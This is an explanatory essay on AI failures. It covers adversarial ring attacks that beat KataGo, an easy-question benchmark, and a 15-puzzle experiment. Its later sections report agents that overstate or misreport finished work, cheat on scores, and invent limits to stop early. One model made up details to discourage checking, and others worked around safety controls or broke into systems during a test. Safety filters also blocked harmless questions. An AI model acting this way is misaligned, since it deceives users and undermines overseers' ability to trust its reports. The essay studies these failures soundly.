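For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a kind of network in which any point on the board can draw directly on information from any other. KataGo and its best-known rivals use convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board by combining information from neighbouring points. The team estimated that the new program reached the level of top humans at 32,768 search steps, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary beat it in only 2.5% of games at 512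 steps, but after retraining, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 steps.

All three defences made attacks take more effort, and each worked well against attackers that could not adapt. That would be enough for someone who plays KataGo for fun, but not against an opponent who can keep a copy of the program and practise on it. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and there appears to be no published attack on a network from 2025 or 2026. KataGo has kept training since then, so its current networks may be harder to exploit.

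### Why does KataGo misjudge rings?

One experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that the ring shape itself causes the mistake. They took positions with a ring and changed the colour of one or two stones to break it. The same groups were still alive or dead, the same moves were still best, and the score differed by a point at most. But many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the difference was concentrated in a few channels of one late layer, and training on ring positions changed the same channels.

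Wu has suggested that the network may miscount the liberties of groups that form a ring. It needs something like a liberty count to judge whether a group is safe, and it could get one by having each stone pass a running total to its neighbours. This works in a group shaped like a tree, but in a ring the total can travel back to where it started, and the network can then count the same liberties again. It might count ten or fifteen liberties for a ring that has five, which would explain why KataGo is so confident just before it loses.

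In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a 2023 essay about the attack, Wu added that such a shortcut would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would have put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method that also handled rings. He was over 70% confident that this was broadly right, and named the convolutional design and the scarcity of rings in the training games as causes. The shortcut resembles what the CoinRun agent learned because it matched the correct rule nearly everywhere in training, but it concerns how to read a position, while the CoinRun agent's rule concerned which goal to pursue.

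The vision transformer result counts against the first of Wu's causes, since a program without a convolutional network made the same mistake. Wu had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, and the result doesn't rule out that a much deeper one would avoid the problem. Scarcity is a better supported explanation. Two months after the ring positions were added to KataGo's training, Wu reported that its evaluations of many of them had changed dramatically and were still improving.

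Scarcity doesn't fully explain the mistake either, because KataGo later saw many rings and still lost to new ones. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the program never learns the general concept of a ring, which human amateurs pick up easily. It learns to handle the particular rings it has seen, and changing a ring's size or the stones inside it is enough to bring the mistake back. They think self-play is a likely cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent that is equally strong and makes the same misjudgements. If both sides misjudge an endangered ring as safe, neither will try to capture it, so the mistake goes unpunished. Idealised versions of self-play would eventually produce a strategy that no opponent could exploit, but real training stops far short of that.

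Self-play is a plausible cause of the weakness, but the experiments don't isolate it. All the strong programs compared learned in broadly the same way, so the fault could instead lie with neural networks more generally. A better test would be to train a Go program against a varied population of opponents and then attack it in the same way.

In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the writer Gwern suggested instead that the newer attacks might work by delaying the disaster for enough moves that the network doesn't detect a problem and the search never explores the right line. Wu replied that most of them were still ring attacks, and that one shouldn't read much into which variant an adversary finds. There are a vast number of ways to arrange a fight around a ring, and an adversary needs only one that wins. If Wu is right, a long list of known attacks would cover only a small part of what a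 defence has to handle.

### Does KataGo deserve to be called superhuman?

Wang and colleagues call a Go program "superhuman" if it beats the best people in normal play. There is strong evidence that the best programs meet this definition. ELF OpenGo, which KataGo has since overtaken, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. The researchers estimate that KataGo at just 512 search steps would be rated about 4,500, when the top human was rated 3,845. *Go has been un-solved* first appeared under a title that disputes this label, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The argument for that view is that if strong human players can reliably beat the strongest programs, the programs aren't better than humans at Go.

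Such ratings assume that a player who beats strong opponents is strong, which isn't true of the adversary. It won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, whose rating the researchers put at 4,395 or more. Under the usual formula, that win rate would place the adversary about 575 points below ELF OpenGo, at about 3,820, which is close to the rating of the best human player. Tony Wang said in an online exchange about the paper that the adversary's results against other programs would suggest it was as strong as a top professional, yet it lost to him, a weak amateur.

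The two sides mostly agree about the facts but disagree about whether "superhuman" should describe average-case or worst-case performance. Tseng and colleagues propose a separate standard for the worst case. They call a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not. None of the programs they tested met this standard. Using separate standards for the average and worst cases seems better than arguing over one word.

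In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading professional, became the first human to win a series against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. He lost the first game and won the next two, apparently without using rings. *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’* (2026), a report in the Korean newspaper 서울신문, credits his win to avoiding fights and quietly securing territory. But Shin had a head start of two stones, according to 천's (2026) account of the second game, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다*. The best player in the world needed two extra stones to beat KataGo at ordinary Go, whereas Pelrine, using the ring trick against an older KataGo-based program, could give it nine and still win.

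## Why do models that prove theorems still get easy questions wrong?

KataGo loses to amateurs who steer it into a rare kind of position, but language models make elementary mistakes even when nobody is trying to trip them up. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Alpöge's *Remark* (2026) gives the proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step. Four days later, Kelly (2026), in *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, announced Google's test of questions that most people find easy. None of the 18 models Google tried answered every question correctly.

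The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each made up of a seed question and three variants that change names, order or layout but test the same skill. The skills include simple arithmetic, sorting a list, following an awkward formatting rule, counting objects and reading a chart. Of the 544 questions, 316 include a picture. The question about coffee mugs without steam is one of the 544, and its correct answer is four. Another shows a neon sign with letters in different colours and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The other three questions in its family show different coloured lettering and ask about each word's second letter, the vowels, or each word's second consonant. Kelly and colleagues gave every model six attempts at each question, without a calculator, web search or other tools.

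### How Google picked the questions

The scores don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that a model had already got wrong. In May and June 2026 they tried each candidate seed four times on each of five models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept a seed only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They screened the variants in a similar way, adding two more models. Reviewers also required that a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person.

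Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so nobody picked the questions to defeat those models. But new models probably share many weaknesses with older ones, so the choice of questions still lowers their scores by an unknown amount.

The researchers also selected questions that people could solve. Four people tried each seed with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and a family stayed in only if at least three of them solved its seed. Human accuracy rose from 80.3% on the original 315 seeds to 90.8% after the researchers removed the seeds that people found hard and others that failed a quality check. This selection favors people when the exam is used to compare them with models.

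Google wrote the exam, used its own Gemini models to generate most of the pictures, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro mark the answers. This doesn't seem to have helped Google much, since OpenAI's models took the top two places. A rival company's model rechecked the answers marked wrong and judged about 3% of them correct or defensible.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *s*, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ, and the chance that all *k* are right is *s*ᵏ. If *s* is 0.97, the chance that the model fails four times in a row is less than one in a million. But it will get all four right only about 88.5% of the time, and that chance falls with each additional attempt. If an agent has a 97% chance of getting each step of a 50-step job right and can't correct mistakes,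 it will finish the job successfully about 22% of the time.

The exam's main score, the family score, is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers in a family right, four for each of four questions. Kelly and colleagues calculate it from six attempts at each question. A question's score is the chance that four attempts drawn at random from the six are all right. This is 1 if all six attempts are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 if three or fewer are. The family score is the product of the four question scores, so a single wrong answer in 24 attempts cuts it from 1 to 1/3. The model's overall score is the average across families.

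The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on single attempts, and their family scores averaged 85.8%. That average is close to the 88.5% above, but a family score requires 16 right answers. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did far better because each one got a few questions wrong repeatedly and nearly all the others right every time.

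Errors could cluster on single questions or on whole families. The results of Gemini 4 Carbon, which got 95.6% of answers right on single attempts, separate the two:

| If Gemini 4 Carbon's errors were | Its family score would be |
|---|---|
| independent on every attempt | 49% |
| clustered on particular questions, but independent between questions | 77.4% |
| as they were in the exam | 80.5% |

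Nearly all the clustering of failures is on individual questions. A model that fails one question in a family is only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. That is surprising if the family tests a single skill that the model either has or lacks.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the extreme case, got 97.8% right with one attempt and only 97.9% with four. Its wrong answers come almost entirely from about a dozen questions that it fails nearly every time, even though it usually gets close variants of them right. Weaker models are more erratic. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the missing family score comes from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right. These halves roughly correspond to what statisticians call bias and variance.

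Kelly and colleagues conclude that top models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability, because the models get at least one of the 16 answers right in practically every family of questions. But a model could meet that standard by answering one version of a question correctly and failing the other three every time. A model that fails the same picture on all six attempts may be unable to count the mugs in that picture, even if it can count mugs in general.

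Small differences in accuracy on single attempts became large differences in the family score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on families. Part of the family gap came from safety filters, which blocked 1.6% of Opus 5.5's responses even though the questions were harmless. Those blocks alone lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

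### Pictures and letters

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. More than half of the counting errors were off by one or had a single wrong element. Models repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. These figures are approximate because an AI judge, Claude Fable 5.2, assigned the causes. A second AI judge chose the same cause in 84% of cases. The 73% also depends on the exam's mix of questions, 58% of which include a picture.

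Before a model processes a picture, software typically cuts it into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, which the network processes along with the words. If the boundary between two overlapping keys is lost along the way, later reasoning can't recover it. Kelly and colleagues varied how much reasoning models did before answering, and their results are consistent with this explanation. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. The result doesn't show at which stage the detail is lost.

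Models also receive text as tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, each converted to a number. "Strawberry" might arrive as two or three tokens, so the model can't see its ten letters directly and must have learned in training how each token is spelled. Older models were notorious for miscounting the letter r in that word. Current models seem to have largely overcome this problem by working through such tasks step by step. On the exam's mathematical and symbolic questions, which include reversing and editing strings of letters, GPT-6.2 Astra's family score was 57.2% at low effort and 98.3% at its highest setting. Small models still make mistakes, and in 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote down a different one.

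UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes a related difficulty. Long multiplication requires keeping track of partial products until they are added. A model that learns by recognising patterns is unlikely to have seen the same large numbers before, so it needs to have learned the procedure. The difficulty lies in what standard training teaches, and a current model may still get the answer right if it can write out its working or use a calculator.

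### A model that could solve only hard puzzles

Models may also learn shortcuts that work on nearly all their training examples but fail elsewhere. This is hard to study in a commercial model, because outsiders don't know what it was trained on. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a model from scratch on data he made himself.

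Bhatia used the 15 puzzle, a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square, in which the player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. A conventional algorithm solved a million randomly scrambled boards. Bhatia wrote each board and its solution as a sequence using 17 symbols: the 15 tiles, the blank, and a full stop meaning "solved". The first 16 symbols give the starting board, and each symbol after that names the next tile to slide. The model, the same type of network as the one behind ChatGPT, then learned to predict the next symbol in those solutions, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

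On 3,000 boards that weren't in its training data, the model played exactly the algorithm's moves 2,996 times, solved the puzzle by another route twice and failed twice. It couldn't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements and the model was trained on a million.

Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move from solved. It made a few moves and tried to slide a tile that was stuck. He also gave it a board that was already solved, where it only had to output the full stop, but it played a few moves and failed again. It had assigned its opening mistakes a probability of more than 97%, so a user who checked its confidence would have had no warning.

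The trouble came from the choice of training boards. A randomly scrambled board is almost never close to solved. Most take at least 30 moves to solve, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 or fewer, so a set of a million random boards will probably contain none that easy.

The model's training data contained a million nearly solved boards, since every solution passes through one just before the end, but they appeared only after a scrambled start and a long list of moves. The model had apparently learned to continue from a scrambled start, which was all its training required, without learning to recognise a finished puzzle regardless of what came before it. Its accuracy was nearly perfect at the difficulty levels common in training and dropped sharply on easier boards, whereas people who learn the puzzle fail on the hard ones.

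KataGo may have trouble with rings for a similar reason, since rings were rare in its training games. Someone who knew about the gap in the 15 puzzle training data could presumably fill it by adding easy boards. Gaps in a general language model's training data are harder to identify.

Bhatia's model learned a single task and only by imitation, whereas commercial models train on far more varied data and then go through reinforcement learning. His experiment therefore shows how a system can be good at hard problems and bad at easy ones, but not that GPT-6.2 Astra fails its dozen questions for the same reason. Shortcuts seem to cause some of the failures in Google's exam. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For instance, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed the crucial condition.

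### What does jagged intelligence tell us about how models think?

"Jagged intelligence" is the usual name for this mixture of strengths and weaknesses. The boundary between what a model can and can't do zigzags, with some very hard tasks inside it and some trivial ones outside. People have uneven abilities too, but one skill is a fair guide to their similar skills. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly do long division. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that the same inference is unsafe for AI.

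Mitchell argues that these systems don't understand or reason as people do. People learn by acting in the world, out of curiosity and because they care what happens, while a language model learns to predict text that others have written. She takes its strange mistakes as evidence that any internal model of the world it has isn't like ours. She cites an experiment at Apple that added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, whatever their size. Every model Apple tested did substantially worse when such details were added. Those models are now old, but 2026 models made a similar kind of mistake on the altered riddles in Google's exam.

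Mitchell also warns that a high score may have little to do with the skill a test is meant to measure. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes an AI system that answered questions about scientific diagrams well even after researchers removed the diagrams. Something in the wording had given away the answers. She compares the system to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. A psychologist found that the horse failed if it couldn't see the questioner, whose face unintentionally signalled when to stop.

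That explanation is hard to apply to new mathematics, because nobody knows the answer in advance. An AI solved the unit distance problem, one of many posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, by combining two areas of mathematics in an unexpected way. Mitchell accepts that this is creative, but she wants to know how many wrong approaches the model tried first and how it recognised the right one. She also doubts that anyone can say how much such a proof differs from the model's training data when that data may cover most of mathematics.

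Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who agrees that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". But he has also argued that predicting text well requires a model of the world and that neural networks learn one, so one can accept that AI is jagged without accepting Mitchell's explanation.

The opposing view is that elementary mistakes belong to a stage of development, and that the floor of reliability rises with each generation. Kelly and colleagues provide evidence for this, because they also tested a number of older models. Some of those, such as GPT-5.5, were on the panel that the researchers used to choose the questions, so their low scores are partly a result of that choice. The models below were not on the panel:

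| Model line | Earlier version | Family score | Later version | Family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 5.6 | 54.2% | 6.2 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5 | 32.9% | 5.5 | 67.6% |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 47.3% | 5.5 | 63.0% |
| Gemini Flash | 3 | 31.7% | 3.8 | 56.8% |
| GPT Luna | 5.6 | 28.6% | 6 | 25.6% |

Four of the five model lines improved a great deal. The fifth, a small, fast model called Luna, fell slightly, but well within the margin of error. Whether a particular user now gets better answers to easy questions therefore depends on which model they use. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reported in June on another test that suggested some newer models were less smart than older ones, so models may not be improving on every kind of question.

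Developers may have trained their newer models on questions like these, since examples of models failing easy questions circulate widely on social media, where the researchers began their own collection. But the developers can't have trained these models on the exam itself, which came out after the models did, and Google is keeping 432 of the exam's questions private for future tests.

The rising scores are good evidence that elementary mistakes are becoming rarer, at least in the larger models. They are weaker evidence against Mitchell, because a model could make fewer mistakes and still find different things difficult than people do. This was the case in Google's exam, where people were least accurate on mathematical and symbolic questions and most accurate on vision, while the models' results ran in the opposite order, from 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions down to 83% on vision.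 Across 19 narrower skills, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The researchers had picked questions that defeat models, which may exaggerate the contrast. If models were coming to work more like people, this correlation should move toward zero and then turn positive in later generations, even on new questions chosen without regard to what models get wrong.

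## Why do capable agents hand over work that only looks finished?

A user can tell that a model has miscounted coffee mugs by looking at the picture, but on a long job the user often sees little beyond the agent's own report. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that such reports had often misled him in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay on the blog of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. He had been giving research projects, large software changes and other long, hard tasks to Anthropic's then-new Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. He wrote that the models overstated their results, stopped early and called the work complete, and sometimes cheated without making that clear.

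### What the agents reported and what they had done

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce the experiments in a published paper and try some variations. The model often skipped substantial parts without saying so, though he had told it to be thorough. Its final report in these cases was typically a long list of things it had done, sometimes with check marks. The simple check was to ask whether it had completed the full instructions, and it usually answered at once that it hadn't.

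In another job, Opus 4.5 was supposed to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between tasks while it waits for something, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and did no testing. The existing tests passed only because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old versions and convert everything, and it again left part of the work undone without mentioning it.

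Sometimes the agent had evidence that its work had failed. An agent setting up new computers ran a script that printed error messages, then reported that the job was done. Trying to use one of the computers was enough to expose the failure. Another agent built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but they revealed one of the intermediate answers. Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, and the agent showed him a neat sample without comment. It found the flaw immediately when he asked if there were any issues.

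Agents also passed on other agents' cheating. Greenblatt had several agents work in parallel on ways to raise a score, then asked another to merge the results and describe the differences. One approach was plainly cheating. The merging agent gave enough detail in its summary for a careful reader to work this out, but didn't flag it, and he wasted time tuning the combination. The agent identified the cheating as soon as he asked.

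A similar problem arose with exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws. Simulating one part of an attack is a normal way to develop the rest, but the models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as full successes. A user could have caught this by asking which parts had run against the real target. Greenblatt found that he could often prevent the worst cases by explaining beforehand what counted as cheating.

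Greenblatt wanted agents that could work for long periods without him. He instructed Opus 4.5 to overcome its tendency to stop early, but it often didn't follow the instructions. He then gave it a checklist, and a program that kept it running until it output a sentence stating that it had gone through the whole list. The model sometimes output the sentence when it wasn't true. It also cited time limits that didn't exist, and if he gave it a budget, it used the budget as a reason to stop. Splitting the work into smaller tasks and having other agents review them mostly solved the problem, but this slowed the work, and the reviewers were easy to mislead.

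### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking. On many kinds of task, a model with this tendency tries to look successful, even if that gets in the way of doing well. He speculates that most of this behaviour comes from a jumble of separate habits that were rewarded in training. He doesn't think the model has a single hidden goal.

For example, Opus 4.5 would often declare a job finished just before it ran out of room in its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Some training setups may have cut off attempts that ran past the limit and scored them as failures. A model trained that way could learn to wrap up early without having any interest in deceiving the user. Greenblatt suggests similar histories for other habits:

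| Habit | How training may have encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Skipping the parts most likely to go wrong | An obvious failure lowers the score, but a grader may miss an omission |
| Stopping before the context window is full | Long attempts may have lost points or failed outright |
| Leaving existing tests alone, even when they test the wrong code | Training may have penalised changes to tests as reward hacking |
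| Writing narrow tests that are sure to pass | Failing tests tended to come with low scores |

These are guesses about training that outsiders can't inspect. But they explain why these models mostly admitted their failures at the first direct question. We would expect a system with a settled aim of hiding its failures to keep hiding them under questioning.

Those quick admissions also suggest that the models weren't simply unaware of what they had left out. But Greenblatt cautions that a model may be able to find a fault when asked about it without having noticed it while writing its report. When he asked Opus 4.5 about its imaginary time limits, it replied that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He gives that answer little weight because the model probably understands its own workings no better than another model could from reading the transcript.

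A reader who commented at Redwood Research asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't judge it accurately. Greenblatt concedes that many of his examples could be partly failures of ability. The computer setup is hard to explain that way, because the script had printed the errors and the agent could describe them when he asked.

If the hypothesis is right, the behaviour should be worst where work is hardest to check, because a grader there gives the same score to finished work and to work that only looks finished, and the second kind usually takes less effort. Greenblatt's experience fits this. He saw fewer problems on ordinary programming, where tests catch many mistakes. Cheating was most common when a task was very hard, no program could score it cleanly, and the cheat was close to something the model would legitimately do, as with simulated parts of an exploit.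 On some such tasks, the models cheated well over half the time. On conceptual writing, where programs are little help with grading, they barely seemed to try, though he thinks this has partly different causes.

However, his tasks don't isolate the effect of being hard to check. The hardest to check also tended to be long and close to the limit of what the models could do, and either could make an agent cut corners. On the other hand, overstatement is easiest to miss in work that is hard to check, so a user's impressions probably understate how common it is in such work.

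### How far does one user's experience go?

Greenblatt's account is one expert's impressions, supplemented by what other people told him, and it contains few counts. He used the models in an unusual way, often running them unsupervised for long periods on tasks at the limits of their abilities. He expects people who work closely with a model on typical programming tasks to see less of this.

He also couldn't compare the two models cleanly, because he changed what he was working on at about the time Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6 left jobs badly incomplete much less often, which he attributes mostly to its context window being five times as large. But he saw far more outright cheating from it, perhaps because he had begun giving it the kinds of tasks where cheating is more likely.

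The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz reports similar behaviour in *Vibe physics*, his account of supervising Opus 4.5 through a research calculation using only written instructions. The calculation was meant to correct a prediction about the shape of the spray of particles from colliding electrons and positrons, at a point where the standard approximations break down. In the first of seven stages, Claude did 7 of the 14 tasks and announced that it was ready for the second stage, an error anyone could have caught by counting the completed tasks.

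Within days Claude had produced a professional-looking draft whose graphs matched expectations. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the graphs match instead of looking for the underlying errors. He later asked for a graph with an uncertainty band that combined three sources. Claude dropped one source because it judged the variation too large, then smoothed the curve. By that stage, asking Claude to look for mistakes was not a reliable check, because it no longer found any and sometimes wrote "verified" about things it had not checked.

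The most serious error looks more like an ordinary mistake than an attempt to look successful. Claude had taken the paper's central formula from another physical system without adapting it, and Schwartz, who has written a textbook on the subject, needed hours to confirm that this was the problem. He is proud of the final paper, which contains a new theorem and took two weeks instead of the usual year. Anthropic, which published his account, had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own model's faults. But Schwartz and Greenblatt were using the same model, so their agreement is weak evidence about other developers' systems.

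In the LessWrong discussion of the essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a programmer reported that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something, then said the resulting test failure had existed before its change. It almost never checked, though running the test on the earlier version of the code would have settled the matter. Another reader mentioned agents in AI Village, a public experiment with groups of AI agents, that "completed" a hacking challenge by marking its tasks as completed.

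The discussion also covers a case from Anthropic's documentation involving Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had not made generally available. A second agent was supposed to be working on part of Mythos Preview's job but had never started. When the user asked why it was taking so long, Mythos Preview made up technical details and warned that checking on the work would delay it. A simple check of whether the second agent was running would have revealed the problem.

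### Is "misaligned" the right word?

A laboratory employee, apparently Sam Marks of Anthropic, wrote the most substantial reply to Greenblatt in that discussion. (Another commenter calls him Sam, and Greenblatt's essay thanks Marks for his comments.) Marks called the essay one of his favourites on the site and accepted that the behaviour was more common than he had thought, but he still defended describing current models as "pretty aligned".

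He pointed out that a few years earlier it had seemed plausible that models this capable would persistently pursue harmful goals, scheme against their training and oversight, or strategically cover up their mistakes. In his view, current models don't do these things, and they generally admit mistakes when someone asks directly. He attributed the behaviour Greenblatt describes to learned rules of thumb, which makes it easier to detect than a strategy would be and less likely to do harm beyond making the models less useful for certain tasks. He added that people who treat each newly discovered flaw as bad news about alignment should treat the absence of these worse ones as good news.

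Greenblatt agreed with much of this. His essay had already said that the behaviour did not seem to reflect coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. He disagreed about how good the news was. He had put the chance that models at this level would be scheming at about 2%, so their not scheming changed his mind only a little. He had also wrongly expected companies not to release models that cheated so obviously, because he thought the problem would be easy to train away. But he was somewhat surprised that models so prone to cheating would admit it so readily.

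Other evidence challenges Marks's claim about admissions more directly than the rest of his case. Mythos Preview gave a false explanation when the user asked what was wrong. When a commenter raised this, Marks replied that the examples came from various versions of the model. He acknowledged that early versions had, in rare cases, taken steps to conceal mistakes, which he found terrifying to read about, but he believed the final version no longer did. Admissions can also mislead. Schwartz found that Claude gave the answer he seemed to want if he pressed it for long enough, so a confession in response to an accusing question may be partly an attempt to agree.

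Marks is right that "misaligned" can suggest a machine with plans of its own, which Greenblatt doesn't claim to have seen. But alignment also concerns how a system uses its abilities. An agent that can report a failed script but tells its user the job is done is not using its abilities as the user intends. The two men also disagree less in practice than their argument over the word implies, because Marks doesn't think current models are aligned enough to take over alignment research.

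Greenblatt wrote that he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this "pathologically dishonest", though he allowed that traits found together in people may not go together in AI. One answer is that human employees also oversell their work, for much the same reason, since looking competent helps them get hired and promoted. Organisations still get good work out of such people. A developer may even have an easier time than a manager, because retraining one model changes the behaviour of every copy.

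The comparison is less reassuring for someone who has to rely on the work today. A manager learns over the years whose reports to trust. An employee who makes a false report risks their reputation if the manager finds out, but a model may make the same false report in its next session. Schwartz would have expected to check a new graduate student's calculations too, but he wrote that a student would never have given him a complete draft after three days and told him it was perfect.

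### The models of autumn 2026

Anthropic has since replaced the models that Greenblatt and Schwartz used. Opus 4.7 came out a few days after Greenblatt's essay, and one commenter who tried it found that it improved on some of the faults he had described, particularly doing only part of a job. According to the same commenter, a company that supplies training tasks to Anthropic said Anthropic had introduced new rules against some of these behaviours at least a month before the essay appeared.

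On 1 September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its previous models to falsely claim to have completed tasks. But while monitoring the model's use inside the company, Anthropic still found rare cases in which the model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

Stopping early has persisted through several generations of models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers who use its November model, Fable 5.2 sometimes ends its turn on a long task before the work is done. This happens more often at lower "effort" settings, where the model thinks less. But the model may now end with a list of what remains or an offer to continue, so the user at least knows the job is unfinished, which is better than seeing unfinished work checked off. Anthropic suggests adding an instruction not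 to stop while work remains, similar to the instructions that Opus 4.5 often ignored.

Less evidence comes from outside Anthropic. The company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than earlier ones. But Anthropic chose which comments to include, and a clear report can still overstate what an agent has done.

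*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a further weakness in Anthropic's own tests. The company examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model reports its work more honestly when it detects a test, the results would overstate how honest it is with customers.

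OpenAI's models have the problem too, although Greenblatt had heard that its coding agent, Codex, was less prone to overselling. In June 2026 the research organisation METR tried to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work alone on software tasks. The model repeatedly found ways to score well without completing the tasks, so the estimates ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, and METR dismissed them as meaningless. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test to try to get the answers. Neither case shows how often OpenAI's agents misreport their work to ordinary users.

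Mythos 5.2 still overrates some of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's description of an exercise in which teams of scientists used the model on research problems. It was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Even experts find novelty hard to grade, so Greenblatt's hypothesis would predict that overselling persists here. But a model that couldn't tell what was new would make the same mistake.

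## Is a given failure one of ability, aim or consistency?

When a model overrates the novelty of its research, its report alone doesn't show whether the cause is ability or aim. Three tests help to tell such cases apart, and none of them requires access to the model's internal workings:

1. Does the system succeed on some attempts, or when someone asks differently? If it never does, suspect a failure of ability.
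2. Do its errors lean toward what its training rewarded? If so, suspect a failure of aim.
3. Do its errors scatter without a pattern? If so, suspect a failure of consistency.

Suppose a user gives a model a scanned page of expenses and asks for the total twenty times. If the total is wrong every time, even after the user types out the figures, the problem is probably ability. If the total is right seventeen times and the three wrong totals have nothing in common, the problem is consistency. If the totals are right until the user mentions the figure they were hoping for, and then move toward it, the problem is aim.

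Each test can mislead. A system that fails under every wording tried so far may still succeed under another, and a single success may be luck. Errors can also consistently fall in one direction for reasons unrelated to reward, as with a kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high. The evidence for a failure of aim is strongest when changing the reward also changes the errors.

### How OpenAI tested Codex

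*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex, counts a model as capable of a task if a better prompt, a little further training or some other way of drawing out existing ability gets it to do the task. It counts a model as misaligned if the model gives one output when the user would prefer another, even though it is capable of giving the preferred output and of telling when the user wants each one. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that this definition has "various problems and subtleties".

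The researchers used 158 short programming problems with automatic tests. Before each problem, they showed Codex three other problems with solutions, either all correct or each with a subtle bug. For example, a function meant to list the planets between two given planets returned nothing if the user named the farther one first.

Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after good ones, and the gap was greater for larger models. One would expect this of a model that had learned to continue text in the same style, since a better model of code is also better at matching bad code. An instruction to write correct code regardless of earlier bugs helped only a little. The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned, because its results after good examples showed that it could do better.

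The argument has two weak points. The researchers assumed that Codex could detect whether a user wanted buggy code, because they were confident that a little training would teach it to do so. The bugs might also have confused the model, which would be a failure of ability. The researchers thought this unlikely because Codex was trained on public code that is full of such bugs.

Later work makes the second worry harder to dismiss. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) gave four other models the opening lines of a function and asked them to finish it. On one set of problems, they succeeded 41% to 55% of the time when the lines were sound, 0.5% to 3% when the lines contained a potential bug, and 4% to 9% when they were given no opening lines. The paper conjectures that the models couldn't work around the bugs, partly because good programs rarely contain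 examples of this. But the task was harder than OpenAI's, because Codex could ignore the bad examples and write a clean function.

### Invented answers and flattery

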